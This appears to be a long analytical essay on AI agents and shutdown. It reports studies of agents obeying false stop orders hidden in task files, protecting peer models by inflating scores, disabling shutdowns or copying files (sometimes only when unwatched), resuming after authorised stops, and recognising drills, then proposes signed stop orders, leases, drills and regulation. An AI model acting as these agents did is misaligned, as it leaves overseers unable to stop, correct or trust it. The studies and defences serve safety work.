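Anyone can easily switch off an agent that stops whenever it reads a stop order. Biyani and colleagues hid the overseer's emergency halt message in data that the agent had to read for its Terminal-Bench task, such as a spreadsheet or a code file. The correct response was to ignore the message, because it came from the material the agent was working on. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 tests, and Qwen stopped in none.

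A customer of the photograph company could exploit this by typing a false emergency halt into a refund request. Every agent that read the message might stop, including any replacement that took the same request from the queue. After such an attack, a company might train its agents to distrust stop orders, and some would then ignore the engineer.

The results suggest a trade-off between obeying genuine stop orders and resisting false ones. Qwen never stopped for a false order, but it was the worst at obeying genuine unsigned orders on Terminal-Bench. Gemini was among the models most likely to obey both kinds. The trade-off isn't exact, since DeepSeek V4 Pro did fairly well on both measures, failing to comply with 6.7% of genuine orders and obeying 5 of the 32 false ones. The individual rates are also uncertain because each model was tested on only 32 false orders, 20 of them in code files.

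The agents had no signature check in the tests with false orders, so they had to judge each order by its wording. The tests don't show how many false orders a signature check would have stopped.

### Agents that protect other agents

In a service made of several agents, one agent may have to supervise or shut down another. Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at two Californian universities studied whether it would. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that they tested seven models at a fictional company. An agent had to assess another model's work or manage the files that contained that model. If the agent did its job honestly, the other model would be shut down, and the instructions never asked the agent to prevent this.

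Some agents protected the other model by raising its scores above the shutdown threshold, changing the setting that enabled the shutdown, or copying the model's files to another server. Others protected it only when they believed nobody was watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when company records showed that it had worked well with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's files in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and call the shutdown unethical.

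The very high rates call for caution. *Peer preservation in LLMs* describes an independent replication with five models and 50 runs per condition. The agents again protected the other model, usually more often when the two had a good history. But the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points. Potter and her colleagues also got different results when they reran that model with their own unchanged software. The provider may have changed the model in the meantime, so the 99.7% figure may no longer describe the version people use.

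The repeat experiment also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low mark. The four models tested this way protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems and fits one of the explanations that Fortune (2026) quotes from Potter and her colleagues, a general aversion to harming other agents. Song told Kahn that her team doesn't know the cause.

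Another dispute concerns the agents' instructions. Kahn describes research that Google DeepMind published in March 2026, in which models almost entirely stopped scheming to prevent their own shutdown once the prompts no longer stressed the goal's importance. Song says that her prompts contained no such emphasis, which answers this objection. But the scenarios still gave the agents records about a trusted colleague and an obvious way to save that colleague, and a real service might not provide these.

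Suppose the photograph company adds a sixth agent that reviews the refund agents and shuts down any that make too many mistakes. If the reviewer inflates a faulty agent's marks, the wrong payments continue and the engineer sees a good report. The shutdown fails even though no refund agent resisted it, because it depends on the reviewer's judgement. An operator could avoid this dependence by killing the instance directly.

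Tests of one agent at a time may also underestimate resistance in a team. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it had information about another model, and in 1% when it had none. A Bulgarian news report, *ИИ иска право на самозащита*, describes a test by researchers in Stuttgart and Oxford in which agents tried to prevent a partner's shutdown in 38.3% of cases. They tried more often when more agents took part and when the shutdown seemed more permanent. If that result is confirmed, an agent might accept the routine loss of another agent that a control loop will soon replace, but interfere when someone wants to close the service permanently.

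There is much less evidence from real work. Inc. Russia relays an OpenAI account in which an internal model read that its instance might be shut down for an update. In that account, the model considered scheduling its own restart but instead wrote handover notes and warned the researcher it worked for.

### Why these rates don't measure the effect of chaos training

None of these studies compared models by how often they had lost instances or been terminated at random during training. Qwen and Fable 5 differ in size, training data, reward and much else, so even if Qwen had gone through more crashes in training, nobody could attribute its higher rates to them. Some agents carry on after an authorised stop without any known chaos training, so such training isn't necessary for shutdown resistance. The studies don't show whether it would increase that resistance.

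Training agents with chaos engineering could plausibly make them either more or less likely to resist shutdown. Many of the agents that carried on put their task first, and training that rewards an agent for getting past crashes might strengthen that habit. But Gemini 2.5 Pro often delayed its shutdown to submit or save its answers. An agent that had lost its work to hundreds of random terminations might learn to save after every step, so it would have less reason to delay when told to stop.

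The studies also mostly cover orders given to the agent or to another agent. They don't include an engineer switching off a component that the agent looks after. An agent that obeys orders to stop its own work might still restart that component.

### The experiment that would answer the question

No published experiment appears to have trained the same model with and without injected terminations and then measured its response to stop orders. Such an experiment would randomly assign identical copies of one model to four groups, all trained to repair services. The first group would face no terminations or stop orders, the second would face random terminations, the third would face authorised stop orders, and the fourth would face both. Every group would train for the same number of episodes, so that extra practice couldn't explain differences between them.

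The reward also has to be the same. An agent could earn one point for repairing a crash and one for leaving a stopped component off. If it earned points only for running components, the reward would penalise obedience, and the experiment could not separate that effect from the effect of terminations. A second version could test that reward deliberately.

After training, the researchers would count the crashes each agent repaired and the stop orders it ignored or undid. The orders should cover the agent itself, one component and the whole service, and some should take a form the agent never saw in training. The researchers would have to turn off the control loops during part of the test, or they might blame the agent for a restart by ordinary software. They would also need to watch long enough to catch a subagent or scheduled job resuming the work. The test would need false orders too, since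 an agent that obeyed a stop order from anybody would otherwise look perfect.

The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented numbers.

| Training | Crashes repaired | Stops ignored or undone, outcome A | Stops ignored or undone, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 2% | 2% |
| Terminations only | 90% | 6% | 6% |
| Authorised stops only | 60% | 1% | 1% |
| Both | 90% | 1% | 5% |

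In both outcomes, terminations alone raise disobedience by 4 percentage points, which would be direct evidence that chaos training breeds resistance. When training also includes stop orders, the effect of the terminations disappears in outcome A, so the company gets an agent that recovers from crashes and obeys. In outcome B, terminations still add 4 points, and the company has to choose how much obedience to give up for better recovery. If the first two rows had the same rate of disobedience, there would be much less reason to worry about chaos training, at least for that model and reward.

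Because the failures are rare, the researchers would need about 1,640 independent tests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.4% to 2.8% at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to repeat the training several times per group, because two copies of a model trained the same way can turn out differently by chance. Five repetitions per group would mean training 20 models.

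Much of the material for a test already exists. SREGym can supply thousands of combinations of faults and components, and Biyani and colleagues have released the software for their signed stop orders. Using a small open model would keep the cost down, but the results might not apply to larger models. In the replication of Potter's study, smaller models in the Qwen 3.5 family tended to protect other agents more than larger ones did, though this tendency didn't decline steadily with size.

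## Ways to keep fault tolerance and a working stop

A company can make its services easier to stop without waiting for that experiment. The engineer with the faulty refund agents had to change several settings and cancel the queued tasks because the programs that could restart the agents had no record of her order to stop them. The most direct remedy is to give those programs a record of stop orders.

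### A stop order that recovery software has to check

Suppose the company keeps its stop orders in a small database, separate from the desired state. Each order records what has to stop, who ordered it, why, and who may reverse it. The engineer signs the order with a secret key, and software with the matching public key can check that she issued it and that nobody has altered it. Before any program starts a refund agent or gives one a task, it must check for a valid order covering that agent or task. If it finds one, it doesn't start the agent or assign the task. A crash doesn't create a stop order, so crashed instances still restart as before.

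The order to stop has to cover tasks as well as instances. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposal for testing AI agents, extends shutdown to any programs or tasks the agents have started, and warns that stopping an agent can trigger more activity. The company therefore needs a record of which agent started what. If that record has gaps, the engineer may have to interrupt unrelated tasks to be sure of stopping the right ones.

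A stop that is too broad also disrupts more than it needs to. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that in June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Perez argues that checking a shutdown order and carrying it out should not depend on the agent that has to stop. Biyani and colleagues tested signed orders that let the agent decide whether to stop, and some agents confirmed the signature and kept working. In the refund service, the software that launches instances and hands out tasks would check the orders, and it would do so on machines the agents can't reach.

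The company could let any on-call engineer order the service to stop but let only its owner and the head of security reverse the order. Perez recommends that a government's emergency orders expire after a short period unless the agency renews them, which protects businesses from orders the agency has forgotten. If the company's own stop orders expired automatically, agents that nobody had fixed would restart, so a reminder to the engineer is safer.

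The designers also have to decide what happens when the recovery software can't read the orders.

| Rule when the orders are unreadable | After a crash | After an authorised stop |
|---|---|---|
| Start anyway | The service recovers | Stopped agents may come back |
| Start nothing | Lost instances stay down | The stop holds |
| Rely on the last copy read for up to ten minutes, then start nothing | The service recovers during those ten minutes | Software may miss a new order for up to ten minutes |

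Starting nothing is less disruptive than it sounds, because running instances continue. If one of the five refund agents crashes while the database is unreachable, four are left. The danger is a power cut that takes down the agents and the database together. If the software that restarts the database must read the stop orders first, neither the database nor the agents will ever come back, so the database must be exempt from this check. For most services the third rule seems a reasonable compromise, but the company might choose the second for agents that can pay out money.

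This remedy fails if the company overlooks a program that can start agents, such as an old scheduled job that never checks for stop orders. A check on the agents' credentials would catch more of these cases. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product of this kind from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. An operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios cites no independent test of that claim. The product cannot stop an agent that has obtained credentials from somewhere else.

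### Permission to run that expires

A stop order works only if it reaches the software that enforces it. A lease avoids this problem because it is permission to run that expires at a set time unless something outside the service renews it. Suppose the payment system accepts a refund agent's key only while the lease is valid. An engineer can then stop the payments by not renewing the lease. If the lease lasts L minutes, payments end within L minutes of the last renewal, including those from a copy of the agent that she doesn't know about.

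That holds only if the agents can't renew their own lease or change the payment system's clock. The lease also doesn't reverse payments already made.

The drawback is that a fault in the renewal software can stop a healthy service. Suppose the company renews the lease every two minutes, the agents pay two refunds a minute between them, and the renewal software breaks down 25 times a year. Twenty breakdowns last 5 minutes, four last 30 minutes and one lasts three hours. The table compares two leases.

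| | 10-minute lease | 4-hour lease |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time payments can continue after the last renewal | 10 minutes | 4 hours |
| Refunds paid in that time | 20 | 480 |
| Downtime from twenty 5-minute breakdowns | None | None |
| Downtime from four 30-minute breakdowns | 84 minutes | None |
| Downtime from one 3-hour breakdown | 171 minutes | None |
| Total downtime in a year | 255 minutes | None |

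When a breakdown begins, the short lease has nine minutes left on average, so a 30-minute breakdown causes about 21 minutes of downtime. The yearly total is nearly five times the 53 minutes that a 99.99% availability target allows. The long lease causes no downtime, but it could let 460 more wrong refunds through.

The company can use both. Agents could read messages and draft decisions under a four-hour lease and make payments under a ten-minute one. A stop order would normally end the work within seconds, and the lease would limit the damage if the order failed. Perez also proposes a delay before some actions become final, such as holding a transfer before settlement. If the company held every refund for a day, it could still cancel all 480.

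Engineers who practise chaos engineering will want the renewal software to survive failures too. They might run a copy in each region, with a control loop to replace lost copies. If an engineer kills one copy to let the lease run out, another copy will renew the lease. The renewal software therefore has to check for stop orders as well.

A lease also loses its value if a program renews it whenever the service passes its health checks. The agents that paid refunds to people who never asked for them were healthy in that sense. Perez similarly argues that the result of a proposal to put leases into computer chips depends on who decides about renewal and on what evidence. Axios traces that proposal to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that in 2024 described chips that would need valid authorisation to work. The think tank says existing versions of the technology would need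 hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

OpenAI has adopted a similar default for alarms. In July 2026 its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. According to Axios, OpenAI staff must now pause an agent's activity when monitoring software flags it as apparently dangerous, unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. People still carry out the pause, though OpenAI says it wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

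### Stop drills

A company can't tell whether its stop orders and leases work until it uses them. A stop drill is a planned test in which someone gives an authorised stop to a running system. The hypothesis is that activity will fall to zero and stay there, so the drill fails if the system recovers, even though the same recovery would be a success in a Chaos Monkey experiment.

| Measure | How to take it | A fault it could reveal |
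|---|---|---|
| Time to full stop | From the order to the last action of any agent it covers | An agent finishes its batch of refunds first |
| Activity that remains | Payments, tool calls and model requests after a deadline, such as five minutes | A forgotten subagent is still working |
| Restarts within a day | Any agent or task that starts again before someone reverses the order | A nightly job starts new agents |

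The measurements should come from outside the agents, for example from the payment system's log. *Safe AI Evaluation* proposes an independent verifier that checks whether the related work has stopped. An agent's reply is not enough, because an agent may agree to stop and later resume.

The company should first put test refunds in the queue, so that it doesn't mistake an idle service for a stopped one. It should also cause crashes during the drill, for example by restarting a control loop or cutting off a data centre, because a stopped service is most likely to come back during recovery from a crash. Engineers can't rehearse every combination. Tseitlin makes the same point about failures in general in ACM Queue, and recommends listing and ranking the possible ones. Here the list would contain every program that can start an agent.

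A shutdown drill starts with the order to stop, so it doesn't test whether anyone would have noticed the problem. Detection can be the weaker part. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks and never caught half of them.

Suppose the service passes every drill. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the drills are independent. The largest p that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is the upper bound with 95% confidence:

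p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 drills the bound is about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

| Drills without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one drill a week |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 12 weeks |
| 52 | 5.6% | 1 year |
| 300 | 1.0% | almost 6 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 58 years |

A single failure in 300 drills raises the bound to about 1.6%. Stopping 300 instances with one order counts as one drill, because a fault in the order or the database would affect them all. The bound applies only to conditions like those tested. Drills on weekday mornings provide little evidence about a Sunday night, and results from before a model change may not apply after it.

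The same calculation applies to rockets. American launch rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required the systems that end a dangerous flight to have a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. Showing this only by testing the whole system would take about 3,000 successes in a row. The rules instead required an analysis that combined the reliability of the components and allowed for storage, transport and operating conditions. A software company can run thousands of drills on copies of its service, but it needs a similar analysis to account for faults the copies share and ways they differ from the live system.

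No company appears to have published results from regular stop drills on a live AI service. The nearest published work consists of plans, such as the one for an independent verifier in *Safe AI Evaluation*. Perez calls for an interruption plan that is agreed before an AI system goes into use and binds every party whose cooperation would be needed to stop it. A drill would be a natural way to test such a plan.

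### What the law requires

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop provisions in seven, which come from the European Union, China, South Korea, Vietnam and California. None of the provisions he reproduces requires a drill. The EU's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Perez points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state or require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

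The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that had not become law by early October, goes further on confirmation. It would make large AI companies maintain the ability to shut their systems down. It covers companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from a system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. If the government ordered a shutdown, the company would have to confirm the shutdown, and the government would then verify it by audit, inspection or other means. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring such an order.

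That check would come only after a real emergency, because the bill doesn't require drills. The bill also excludes structured testing from its definition of an incident, so a company would probably not have to report an agent that sabotaged a drill meant to stop it. But it would have the government write rules on shutdown capability and publish voluntary standards, and either could include drills.

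A bill introduced in the Montana Legislature would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to return it to human control within a reasonable time, and to review and test a risk management policy every year. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that legislators removed the shutdown requirement before the bill passed. The Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires only that they develop a reasonable risk management policy.

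Financial law already requires a tested stop for some automated systems. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), investment firms that trade by algorithm must test, as part of a yearly self-assessment, whether certain controls can withstand heavy order flows or market stress, including the emergency stop, or "kill functionality". The Dutch financial regulator, AFM, lists kill functionality in a self-assessment template. The rule applies whether or not the algorithm uses AI. But the test covers whether the stop works under strain, not whether a trading program stays off afterwards.

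Launch law again offers a model. The federal regulation *14 C.F.R. § 417.115* required launch operators to test their safety equipment, retest it after corrections and show the regulator reports of failed tests on request. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) bases the standard for a flight safety system on the harm a failure could do. The strictest standard applies if a reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 casualties on average. An AI law could likewise require more drills for a system that runs a power station than for one that pays refunds.

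### Training that includes both kinds of event

The remedies so far work without the agent's help. Training could also make the agent less likely to undo a stop, and this training matters most for orders about components the agent looks after. It has to include both accidents and authorised stops, make them look different, and reward the right response to each. Training for the agent that maintains the picture service might include the following events.

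| Event | Response that earns the reward |
|---|---|
| An instance crashes | Restart it |
| An instance stops under a valid order | Leave it off and report the order |
| An instance crashes while an order covers the whole service | Leave it off |
| Someone with authority reverses the order | Restart it |
| A file the agent is reading contains a false order | Keep working and report the file |
| The agent can't read the stop orders | Ask a person |

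Without the third and fourth events, an agent could learn a cruder rule, such as restarting after every crash or never restarting anything that has ever been under an order.

The ratio of stop orders to crashes matters too, because an agent that restarts everything loses few points when stop orders are rare. The developers can add more stop orders or penalise wrong restarts more heavily. Suppose the penalty is 1 for leaving a crashed instance down and c for a wrong restart, and p is the probability that someone ordered the stop. The average penalty is pc for restarting and 1 − p for leaving the instance off, so restarting is better only when p is below 1/(1 + c), which is 10% when c is 9.

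An agent trained on equal numbers of crashes and stop orders may act as if half of all outages were stop orders, and leave crashed instances down whenever it is unsure. Asking a person at 3 a.m. also takes time. These drawbacks of the remedy are smallest when the agent can nearly always read the stop orders.

A company that selects among designs has to exclude the hours under a stop order from its availability scores, as the selection model showed. That removes the penalty for stopping but doesn't favor designs that stop, so the company also has to reject any design that runs during those hours.

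No published study appears to have tested this mixture on agents that repair services. Until someone does, training is best used to supplement outside enforcement, because a company can inspect a rule in its recovery software more easily than a behavior a model has learned.

### Agents that recognise drills

Systems may learn to behave well only in drills, as Ofria's digital organisms did in his tests. Stop orders may also reveal to systems that they are being tested. In the real developers' sessions that Biyani and colleagues used, outside judges' average estimate of the probability of a test rose from 0.43 to 0.79 once the stop order appeared. Orders looked less like tests when they came later in a session, with an average of 0.85 near the start and 0.74 near the end.

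The company can make drills harder to recognise by sending them through the same channel as real orders, with the same keys, at random times, both early and late in long tasks. If every drill ends after an hour, an agent could learn to save its work and wait, so the company should end some drills by retiring the instance for good. It should also take the same measurements during real stops, to see whether agents behave worse in them than in drills.

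Outside enforcement doesn't depend on whether the agent can tell a drill from an emergency, because a lease runs out on the same schedule in both. But an agent that could tell the difference might use the time before a real stop to start work elsewhere, and drills would not reveal that.

### Misuse of an easy stop

Anyone who steals the engineer's key could shut down the refund service. Requiring two signatures would make this harder, but it would slow down real stops. If each of two people has a 95% chance of answering within ten minutes, independently of the other, both answer in that time only about 90% of the time. The company could instead let one person stop the service for an hour and require a second signature to extend the stop. This would be an exception to the rule that orders don't expire, and faulty agents could return because the second person is asleep. For agents that can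 do serious harm, letting one signature stop them indefinitely is safer, even though it means accepting some false stops.

Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI-related interruption. A hospital, for example, would still have to be able to triage patients. An unnecessary stop would then do less damage, and staff would be less afraid to order a stop when one is needed.

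There is some evidence that too few stops are a bigger problem than too many. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 recorded incidents of harm involving AI, and found that nobody and nothing stopped the system in about 80% of them. Among AI agents and other highly autonomous systems that someone could in principle have stopped, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. But the incidents come from a database of harms caused by AI, which is unlikely to include many wrongful shutdowns, so the study can't settle how often stops are misused.

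### The cost of frequent drills

Drills count as downtime, and a 99.99% availability target allows only 53 minutes of it a year. If the company stopped the whole refund service for ten minutes every quarter, it would use 40 of those minutes and have 13 left. Keeping the service down for a full day to look for restarts would use 27 years' worth of allowed downtime.

Most drills can therefore take place on a small copy of the service with its own queue, control loops and test refunds. No customer waits for those refunds, so the copy can stay down all day. Running the copy takes a few machines and some of the engineers' time. The company could introduce drills on the live service gradually, as Netflix did with its failure-causing tools, starting with single components and quiet hours.

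Most of the drills have to run on copies of the service, because 300 quarterly drills on the live service would take 75 years. The few live drills check whether results from the copies hold for the live service, and they may reveal a program that can start agents but is missing from the copies.

Engineers also need a way to end a live drill early if it is harming customers. That mechanism overrides a stop order, so an intruder or a badly trained agent could use it to restart a service that someone had stopped for real. Only people authorized to reverse a real stop should have access to it.
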